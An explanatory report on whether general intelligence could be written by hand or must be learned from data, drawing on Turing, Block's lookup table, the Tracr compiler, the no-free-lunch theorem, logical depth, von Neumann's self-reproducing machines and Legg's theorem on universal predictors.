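# Can general intelligence be hard-coded, or must it be learned from experience?

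## What do "hard-coded" and "learned from experience" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people do with their minds. Its researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about where a machine's abilities should come from. Some think people could write a generally intelligent program themselves by working out how reasoning works and putting the rules and facts into code. Others think nobody could write down enough, so a machine has to acquire most of its abilities from experience, roughly as a child does. Some people hold a weaker version of this second view, that hand-coding works for simple systems and fails only above some threshold of complexity.

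Both ideas are about as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a child's brain was presumably like a new notebook, mostly blank, and proposed that machines could learn much as children do. In 1958 another early researcher, Friedberg, wrote that people must either turn translating a language or running an organization into a science so exact that they can tell a machine precisely how to do it, or build a machine that can do it without such instructions. The AI researcher Chollet (2019) quotes both men in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and adds that the hard-coding view then dominated for so long that AI textbooks often left out learning until the mid-1980s.

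In this report, "hard-coded" means written into a system by its designers, and "learned" means set by an automatic procedure that changes the system in response to data. In this section, "experience" means any data a system learns from, whether human text, the system's own interaction with an environment, or artificially generated sequences. For animals and people, the counterpart of "hard-coded" is "innate", which means present without having been learned during the creature's lifetime. The question is whether designers could hard-code a generally intelligent system, or whether learning must set most of it.

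People often argue about a narrower question in place of this one. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun describe a dispute over symbolic reasoning, the step-by-step handling of symbols familiar from algebra. The two sides disagree about whether designers must build it in from the outset or a machine can learn it. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is on the side that thinks machines can learn it. Symbolic reasoning is only one ability, so a system might need it built in and still learn nearly everything else.

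### What counts as general intelligence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions. Several include learning. The psychologist Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Schank defined it as "getting better over time". Others leave learning out. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the ability to solve hard problems". Under Schank's definition, a program that never changes is unintelligent however well it performs, so the definition settles the question without any evidence.

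Legg and Hutter summarize their view as "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regard learning as implicit in this, because it helps an agent succeed in many environments. Learning is then a means to intelligence, and the two sides disagree about whether it is a necessary one.

Following an existing definition, this report treats general intelligence as the ability to reach goals or solve problems across many kinds of task, including tasks the designers did not foresee. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) includes a similar requirement, describing intelligence as coping with possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate. The definition excludes a program that only plays chess, but does not by itself exclude a hand-written program that reasons its way through a new problem.

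*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which definitions of general intelligence differ. Some ask whether a system can already do tasks, others whether it can learn to do them. Definitions also differ on which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or the important part of what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that not even humans are general. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, and the standard used here, "many kinds of task", is modest enough that this report doesn't need to settle the dispute.

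Chollet has the best argument for putting learning into the definition. Designers can "buy" skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, so skill alone reveals little about how a system would cope with something new. He therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and what it has seen. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) builds learning in differently, by listing the stable storage of new information from recent experience among ten core abilities. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

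The disagreement has practical effects. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally thought so. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. Musser wrote the same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, and that by others essential faculties are still missing.

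### Rules and weights

Symbolic AI is the tradition of programs that reason by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. Suppose a programmer types in two facts and a rule:

- Ada is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Cleo.
- If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

A second piece of code, the inference engine, looks for facts that fit the rule's conditions. The first fact fits "X is a parent of Y" if X is Ada and Y is Ben. With Y fixed as Ben, the second fact fits "Y is a parent of Z" if Z is Cleo. Both conditions hold, so the engine adds the statement "Ada is a grandparent of Cleo", which nobody typed in. The rule works for any names and gives exact answers, and a person can check the steps that led to them.

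When a case doesn't fit the rule, such as Ben being Cleo's stepfather, someone has to decide what follows and write another rule. Browning and LeCun report that turning human expertise into rules and facts proved slow and expensive, a problem the field called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Cyc, begun in 1984, is the best-known attempt to overcome it by writing down common sense.

A neural network is made of many simple units joined by connections, rather than such statements. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps. For example, a network with one weight, *w*, might multiply its input by *w*. If *w* is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3, the network outputs 1, so the error is 2. The training procedure uses calculus to find which direction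 of change in *w* would shrink the error, and moves *w* a little that way, perhaps to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the error 1.2. Another step takes *w* to 1.14 and the error to 0.72. A modern network repeats this over huge numbers of examples, with billions of weights changing together. The method works because a slightly better weight gives a slightly better output. It would not work on the grandparent rule, because half of that rule gives no output to improve.

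Several kinds of training differ in where the correct answer comes from. In self-supervised learning it comes from the data, so no person has to label anything. A language model, a network trained on text, receives a passage with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to each possible word. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. Some researchers first train the model on artificial, non-linguistic sequences, a phase called synthetic pre-pretraining.

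In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely, without giving it correct answers to copy. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached unprecedented strength at Go, chess and shogi largely by playing against itself. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Marcus, who favours building more into AI systems, granted that DeepMind's board-game work was perhaps the strongest argument for building in little.

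In-context learning does not change a model's weights. If a prompt gives five words and their translations into an invented code, a large language model can often encode a sixth. The examples improve its performance on the task only while they remain in the prompt.

### Origin, storage and change in use

People arguing over whether a system is "hard-coded" may be arguing about where its information came from (designers, evolution or data), how that information is stored (as rules or weights, for example), or whether the system keeps changing once it is in use. A system can be hard-coded in one of these senses but not in another, as four examples show.

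| System | Origin | Storage | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program with written rules | Its programmers | Explicit rules in code | None |
| Trained network with frozen weights | Mostly data; designers chose the architecture and the training method | Numerical weights | None in the weights; some within a session |
| Newborn foal | Mostly evolution, through its genes | Nervous system | Continuous |
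| Human adult | Evolution and decades of experience | Nervous system, plus notes and books | Continuous |

The chess program is hard-coded in every sense. But its programmers learned chess by playing and reading, so its knowledge comes from their experience rather than its own. Chollet concludes from such cases that the intelligence on display belongs to the people who made the program.

A frozen network is hard to classify because learning produced nearly everything in it, but its weights no longer change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article written after November 2025 for the AI news site Transformer, reports that developers were freezing the weights of their leading models at deployment. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it had already learned. A chatbot that appears to remember a user is typically retrieving notes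 from a separate database. Hand-written software around the model, called its harness, manages its memory, tools and attempts at a task, so the chatbot's memory depends partly on a designer's code.

Marcus notes that many animals can walk and, to some degree, avoid obstacles very soon after birth, before they have had time to practise. Horses are among them, so a foal's walking is largely innate, though its nervous system stores the skill and the foal gets better with practice. Human adults rely more on learning. Chollet holds that people acquire the large majority of their skills and knowledge during their lifetimes, building on innate assumptions about the world and about how to learn.

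You also can't tell whether knowledge was learned from how it is stored. A designer can set a neural network's weights by hand, without any training. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes "and" if both weights are 1 and it switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. Conversely, a program can search through examples and produce an explicit written rule, which is both learned and symbolic. So the success of neural networks is evidence for learning only insofar as training, rather than a designer, set their weights.

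In-context learning makes it hard to say whether a frozen model changes in use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) separates learning, the acquisition of new knowledge, from memory, the ability to keep it. By these definitions, a frozen model can learn during a session but forgets what it learned when the session ends. People disagree about whether this is a serious limit. Optimists, as described in the podcaster Dwarkesh's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argue that a new employee may need six months to become useful, and that a model might one day hold six months of such experience in its prompt. If so, lasting changes to the weights would matter less than they seem to.

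### Why every learner needs a prior

Every learner must have something built in. Suppose a learner is told that 2 and 4 are "yes" and that 3 and 5 are "no". The rules "even numbers are yes" and "powers of two are yes" both fit these examples, but they give different answers for 6, and the examples don't show which is right. A learner's prior, also called its inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour one rule over the other before it sees the data.

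The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, generalizes the point. With the same four examples, the labels for 6 and 7 could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. The "even" rule predicts yes-no. Across the four possibilities, it gets one, two, zero and one label right, which is four out of eight. The "powers of two" rule predicts no-no and gets zero, one, one and two, again four out of eight. Over all possible yes/no labelings, every learner averages 50% on cases it has not seen, so a learner beats chance only if its prior suits the world it is in. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for *n* possible labels, where the average error is (*n* − 1)/*n*.

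This result gives only limited support to the people who often cite it in favour of building in a lot of knowledge. It averages over all labelings as if they were equally likely, and almost all of them are patternless. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data, however, compresses well, so a learner with a broad preference for simple rules (Occam's razor) can do well on many real problems without special knowledge of each.

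Their experiments suggest that neural networks have roughly this preference. Networks designed for images also generalized on tables of data with no spatial structure, such as records of airline delays. Even untrained language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones.

A preference for simplicity is still a prior, and what counts as simple depends on the language of description. In binary, for example, even numbers end in 0 and powers of two contain a single 1, and neither property is obviously simpler than the other. The theorem shows that something must be built in, but not whether it is a few general principles or many facts about objects, people and causes.

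### From everything by hand to almost nothing

Marcus treats cognition as a function of four things, *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* is innate algorithms, *r* is innate formats for representing things, *k* is innate knowledge, and *e* is experience. This gives a scale for comparing positions. At one end, designers supply *a*, *r*, and *k*, and *e* contributes almost nothing. Chollet reports that many early researchers were near this end and expected to solve intelligence by encoding human skills as rules and human knowledge as databases. At the other end, *r* and *k* are zero, and *a* is little more than a procedure for adjusting weights.

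Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, leans towards learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that exploit computing power are most effective in the long run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that each of AI's famous successes had needed much human ingenuity. Chollet wants designers to hard-code a short list of assumptions about objects, agents, number and geometry, which he thinks infants share. Marcus would add more, singling out frameworks for time, space and causality in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

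It is uncertain where AI researchers in general fall on this scale. Marcus wrote in 2018 that their views were largely unknown because few of them ever discussed the matter. But nearly all those who do discuss it take a position between the extremes. *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, published in 2021 as part of AI100, a long-running Stanford review of the field, called either extreme a straw man. Even LeCun, who leans about as far towards learning as anyone prominent, has supported some built-in structure. In a 2017 debate, he said that AI systems needed none of the ten candidates for innate machinery that Marcus listed. Yet his best-known work is on convolution, a hand-designed structure that lets a network detect the same feature anywhere in an image, and he is a co-author of the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which calls for models with strong assumptions about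 the world.

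## Could a generally intelligent program be written without any learning?

A generally intelligent program could, in principle, be written without any learning. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a short program for using them. If someone copies the list to a new computer, the copy immediately has all of the original's abilities, although it has never been trained itself. The network's output depends on the numbers, not on how they were produced, so anyone who knew the numbers could have typed them in and got the same system.

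Typing in a large model's weights by hand would be slow but possible. One person entering a weight every second, without sleep, would need about 3,200 years to enter 100 billion weights, and sixty people would need about 53. The main obstacle is that nobody would know which numbers to type, because training is the only known way to find them for a large model.

The copy's abilities don't depend on having a past, though it's reasonable to say that it inherits the original's. A random number generator could produce the same list by luck, and that model would work just as well without any learning behind it. The chance is far too small to matter in practice, but it means that if any trained model could be generally intelligent, so could a program that never learned anything. The claim that general intelligence must be learned therefore only makes sense as a claim about how anyone could find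 the program.

### Block's lookup table

A program can also do without learning in a much cruder way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines think.

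Block limits the test to an hour. His programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in that time, and keep those in which all the second party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block suggests that the programmers might keep the replies consistent by writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would say.

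The list is finite but enormous. Suppose the conversations are only 500 characters long, which is fewer than a hundred words, and use 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks). There are then 30^500 possible strings, or about 10^738. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^600 were sensible, that would leave about 10^138, far too many to store in an observable universe of about 10^80 atoms. Block's figure for a full hour of conversation is 10^1500 strings. He takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, guesses that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences per conversation.

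He also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 500 characters, it still needs replies to about 30^250, or 10^369, possible inputs.

Block is arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to build the machine. The machine has that capacity, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He compares the machine to a man who looks brilliant playing two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

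Block thinks the lookup machine is unintelligent because its processing is too simple. A history of experience wouldn't fix that, so his argument doesn't count against hard-coding. He says that a machine with built-in general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people designed it. He adds in a footnote that the lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident.

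Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on internal processing. He added that human brains may also only postpone this exponential growth. Dennett's condition is a good guide for engineers whoever is right about the concept of intelligence, because a usable program has to be vastly smaller than a table of everything it could do.

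Another reason the table is no help as a design is that someone intelligent has to think of every reply in it. The table isn't generally intelligent as defined earlier, since its programmers had to foresee every conversation.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing thought the program could be far smaller. In 1950, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of the capacity probably held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) to do well in his test, at least against a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming and saw no need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

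Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable." His estimate also requires them to work every day of the year, which would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 = 1.095 × 10^9 digits. With 250 working days a year, they would write 7.5 × 10^8 digits, and the job would need eighty people.

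But large engineering projects have used more than 3,000 person-years of labour. If Turing was right about the size, and if people had known what to write, they could have finished by 2000, but both conditions are doubtful. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 binary digits each takes up 1.6 × 10^12 digits, which the same sixty people would need about 73,000 years to write. A smaller program might be able to do the same work, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about size.

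Turing's estimate also treats programming as copying out a text, though elsewhere in the paper he gives reasons to think the hard part is knowing what to write. He agrees that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver should stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both appear together, and any rule for that case may lead to a further difficulty. He denies that this makes people something other than machines, because their behaviour could follow laws of nature without following any list of precepts. Those laws could still be hard to find. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. So even a short program can be very hard to work out from its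 behaviour.

Turing's "more expeditious method" was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He said that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was blank enough for people to program something like it easily. They would still have to build a child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another until they found a good one. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in the role of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

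Some of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does now. Turing saw that this is a slow way to teach, because each reward or punishment conveys at most one binary digit of information. To convey 10^9 binary digits in twenty years, a teacher would have to give about 137,000 rewards or punishments a day, or more than one every second. So he wanted the teacher to use language as well.

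Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It might be as simple as possible, or it might have a complete system of logical inference built in. With such a system, if the teacher said "Do your homework now", the machine would record that the teacher had said so, combine this with a stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, and start its homework. Turing had taught one simple child machine a few things himself, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Researchers later built robots based on the same idea.

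Turing's child machine is itself a hand-written program. He noted that a machine that learns might seem paradoxical, because its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, and learning seems to change them. He answered that the designers' rules stay fixed and govern how less important rules change, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In his plan, people write the learning procedure, and the machine acquires most of the rest through education.

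### Writing a network's weights by hand

Designers can also set weights by hand in networks far larger than the two-input "and" unit described earlier. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, neural networks with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers let each position in a text gather information from other positions, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose basic operations correspond to what these layers do. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

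For example, suppose you want a network that reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program has two steps:

1. Mark each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. At each position, attend equally to that position and all earlier ones, and take the average of their marks.

For the string "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr sets the weights so that the layers carry out these steps exactly. The same method works for sorting a list, counting how often each symbol occurs, and checking whether brackets match.

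Tracr has technical limits. RASP programs give definite outputs, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next word. Attention in RASP is all-or-nothing, but in trained models it comes in degrees. Tracr also reserves separate space for each variable in every layer, so its networks are larger than they need to be. Better tools could ease these limits, but even though Tracr chooses the individual weights, people still have to know the algorithm. Programmers know how to sort a list, but nobody has a written procedure for understanding a joke or planning a wedding.

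### If people had the theory

Perhaps programmers don't know how to write such a program only because they lack an idea. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *Artificial Addition* (2007) with a parable about a world where people add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators contain tables of addition facts that experts typed in, for numbers up to one hundred, so asking for two hundred plus two hundred gives an error. Experts think it will take at least a century for calculators to match a twelve-year-old.

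Some people in this world want to store more facts. Others want a machine to learn the relations between numbers by observing apples, as children do, or by reading the Web. Others want to imitate evolution, wait for more computing power, or train neural networks to add without understanding how the networks do it. Yudkowsky thinks they are all avoiding the real problem, which is that they don't know what addition is.

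The arithmetic supports his view. A table of sums for every pair of 32-bit numbers would have 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion. A computer chip instead applies one rule 32 times, from right to left. In each column, it adds the two binary digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the rest. The two digits and the carry are each 0 or 1, so a table of eight rows covers every case. Someone who saw only the giant table might well conclude that nobody could write an adder by hand.

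Yudkowsky also gives a real example. If your burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar. If you then hear that there was a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't a burglar after all. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion, and researchers devised dozens of special logics to get around this. Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks handled such cases in a uniform way. Suppose the chance on a given night is 1 in 100 for a burglary and 1 in 1,000 for an earthquake, and the alarm goes off if and only if at least one happens. After the alarm, the probability of a burglary is about 91%. Once you know about the earthquake, it falls back to 1%, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

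You can use Pearl's theory to combine the numbers, but someone still has to learn from experience how common burglaries are. Addition is unusual because every correct sum follows from one short rule. Most of what a person knows about shops, illnesses or other people follows from no such rule, so designers with a theory of intelligence might be able to build a very good learner but still lack the knowledge it needs.

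Later progress in AI has also undercut Yudkowsky's claim in the parable that clever ideas for getting around one's ignorance somehow never work. The proposals he made fun of included training neural networks without understanding them and getting knowledge from the Web. Developers have since combined these two to make large language models, which can do many things that nobody knows how to program. He may still be right that a short theory exists, but his argument gives no independent reason to expect one, and people have made a lot of progress without one.

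### If nobody can skip the process

An opposite view is that some results take a long time to produce however well you understand them. The physicist Charles Bennett formalized this idea as logical depth. Bennett (2012) explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that an object is deep if producing it from a nearly minimal description takes a lot of computation. Formally, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time *d* is compressible by at least *s* bits. In other words, any account in which the object arose quickly contains at least *s* bits of unexplained assumptions.

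Suppose a 1,000-bit program runs for a year and then prints a million-bit string. A program that simply contains the string could print it immediately, but it would be about a million bits long and compressible by about 999,000 bits. If every other program that prints the string in less than a year is compressible by at least that much, the string is one year deep with 999,000 bits of significance. A million random bits are shallow because their shortest description is roughly the string itself, which can be printed almost immediately.

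Bennett also proved that a fast process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. He calls this a slow growth law and illustrates it with a flask of sterile nutrient. If you add one bacterium, the flask will soon be full of them, but without it you would wait a very long time for bacteria to appear. Copying a deep object barely changes its depth, so one bacterium is about as deep as a flaskful. The law does allow depth to grow slowly, for example over the geological time in which life began, as Bennett (1994) pointed out.

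This fits trained models well, since training one takes an enormous amount of computation and copying it takes very little. If every generally intelligent program is deep, which nobody has shown, then nobody can produce one quickly from shallow materials, even with a perfect theory. But programmers are not shallow materials, because their brains are the product of evolution and decades of experience. When they write down what they know, it is more like adding the bacterium than waiting for life to begin. The law also concerns only the number of computation steps, whatever the computation is about, so a long search or simulation with no contact with the outside world would satisfy it as well as learning from experience would.

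Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) puts the case for experience more strongly. Ana has spent years raising a digital creature called Jax, and a company wants products with that kind of mind but no obligations towards them. Ana thinks it takes twenty years to create the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". She accepts that people could copy the result without limit, but thinks each copy would still have lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect.

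This is a character's opinion in a story, not evidence, but many people share it. Taken literally, it is wrong, because real data compresses well. Incompressibility wouldn't make common sense slow to produce either, since random strings are incompressible but shallow, meaning they can be produced quickly from their shortest descriptions. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser (2007) proved that random sequences are also shallow under two variants of Bennett's measure of depth that limit computing resources.

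Ana's point makes more sense as a claim about depth, that the process has no shortcut. But depth is measured in steps, not years. Jax needed years partly because his human teacher lived at human speed. A faster computer working from recorded data could take the same number of steps in much less time.

A better reason to think experience is necessary is that many facts could have been otherwise. Neither a theory of intelligence nor any amount of computation from first principles would reveal that the Hungarian word for "dog" is *kutya*, or that people in Britain drive on the left. A program has to get such facts from the world, either through data or from people who already know them and type them in.

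## Is there a minimum complexity for a generally intelligent program?

John von Neumann, Alan Turing and Shane Legg each had an idea that seems to support the view that hand-coding fails above some threshold of complexity, but none of these ideas gives a minimum size for a generally intelligent program. Von Neumann's is about machines that build other machines, Turing's is an analogy, and only Legg's is a theorem about programs that learn. In this section, "experience" means a stream of data that a program observes, usually written as 0s and 1s.

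### Machines that build machines

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician von Neumann (1966) described a puzzle from his 1949 lectures. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become much more complicated. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it needs a full description of each thing as well as rules for building it, so you would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last.

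He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those with more can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, for parts about as simple as a switch or a girder, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also said that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it.

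He did have a design for a machine above the minimum. It has three components:

- A builds any machine from a description of it, and uses up the description.
- B turns one description into two copies.
- C has B copy the description, has A build the machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

If the description is of A, B and C themselves, they produce a copy of themselves with its own description, and the copy can do the same. If the description also includes an extra machine, D, the offspring has a part that its parent lacked. Later generations inherit any random change to D's part of the description.

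Crystals also make more of themselves, but they don't pass on variations in this way. Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection, not just for copying. Neither evolving nor copying is the same as intelligence, since a bacterium is above von Neumann's threshold and a chess program that can't build anything is below it.

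Von Neumann's design is also an example of hard-coding, since he worked out on paper what A, B and C must do. So his threshold is no barrier to designers. At most, it suggests they could build something fairly simple and let it evolve into something intelligent. He left open whether machines could evolve from less to more efficient types, partly because he thought "efficiency" needed a clearer definition.

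### Turing's atomic pile

In 1950, Turing compared minds to atomic piles while discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that a few respond with a whole theory. He thought animals' minds were definitely below the critical point, and asked whether a machine could be above it.

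If each idea leads on average to *r* more, one idea produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas, counting the first. That total is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if *r* is 0.9 and 100 if *r* is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

In this argument, *r* matters rather than the size of the program. A pile's size matters because neutrons escape through its surface, but Turing didn't say what would correspond to this in a mind. A small program might have a higher *r* than a huge one, and either might be hand-written or learned. Turing called this passage and the one after it "recitations tending to produce belief" and didn't claim to have shown anything. A later section covers experiments on whether trained models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow.

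### Measuring complexity

Legg's theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The infinite sequence 010101… has low complexity because a short program can print "01" forever. The binary digits of pi look random, but their complexity is also low because a short program can calculate as many of them as you like. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them.

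An object's exact complexity depends on the programming language. But you can run a program from one language in another by adding an interpreter, a program that translates the instructions. If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, switching to the second language adds at most 10,000 bits to the complexity of any object. Legg's results therefore hold only to within a fixed number of bits, a margin that matters little for very complex objects but a lot for simple ones.

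### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple program could learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. He defines a predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and always outputs a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. Legg allows the predictor unlimited data, memory and computing time, but he considers only computable sequences, which are those that some program can print.

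This covers programs that change as they learn. Suppose a neural network trains on each bit as it arrives. Its starting code and the data so far determine its weights at any moment, so the network and its training procedure together are one predictor. The complexity of that predictor is at most the length of the starting code, including any starting weights the code can't generate. A network could therefore have billions of learned weights and still be a simple predictor.

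Any computable sequence has a predictor that is barely longer than the shortest program that generates the sequence. The predictor runs that program to get the next bit. It is purely hard-coded and works for only one sequence.

Some simple predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in 0s forever. If the sequence starts with a million random bits, the program will make about 500,000 mistakes and then no more. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever. Its designers don't need to know those bits, because the program can get them from the data. A program that ignored the data would need all million bits written into it, which is a strong argument for learning.

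Legg proves that no short program can learn everything, however clever it is. His proof uses diagonalization, which builds a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor guesses. For example, if a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on makes it wrong every time.

| Bits so far | Guess | Actual next bit |
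|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, which is easy to predict, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. Its designers might add a rule to guess that the bits will keep alternating if at least two have arrived and they have alternated so far. The same method then gives 1001101010…, and the improved predictor also gets every bit wrong. The new rule stops applying after the third bit because the first three bits don't alternate.

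Every predictor has a contrary sequence like this, and the sequence is never much more complex than the predictor. A program can print it by running the predictor, flipping its guess, adding the result to the sequence and repeating. If those extra instructions take 100 bits, a 5,000-bit predictor has a contrary sequence whose complexity is at most 5,100 bits.

The theorem follows in three steps:

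1. Suppose a predictor can learn every computable sequence with a complexity of at most *n* bits.
2. It can't learn its contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than *n* bits.
3. The contrary sequence is at most 100 bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's own complexity must be more than *n* − 100 bits.

The figure of 100 is only an example, but the actual number is also fixed. To learn every sequence up to a million bits, a predictor must therefore be about a million bits long. More data doesn't allow a shorter predictor, because the proof holds even with unlimited data. Random guessing doesn't help much either. The program that builds the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely bit each time, so the predictor does no better than chance.

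Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this length is enough. Among all programs of at most *n* bits, some number *h* keep printing forever, and the predictor's code includes *h*. To guess the next bit, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have printed enough bits to include it. It then follows the first of these, in a fixed order, that matches the data so far. Eventually only the *h* endless programs print that many bits, and the data rules out those that print something else. Writing down *h* takes at most about *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length. For *n* = 1,000,000, *h* takes about 1,000,041 bits.

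No program can calculate *h* for every *n*, because no general method can tell which programs will keep printing, and *h* can't be learned from the data either. Legg also proves that some individual sequences require a complex predictor, and he concludes that the extra complexity must be information that nobody could learn just by observing the sequence. So if anything, the theorem shows that a predictor this powerful needs a lot built in, not that complex abilities must come from experience.

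Under the theorem, the required program length rises by about one bit for each extra bit of complexity, so there is no threshold in the usual sense either. Legg argues that the same limits apply to reinforcement learning, because the agent has to predict which actions will bring reward.

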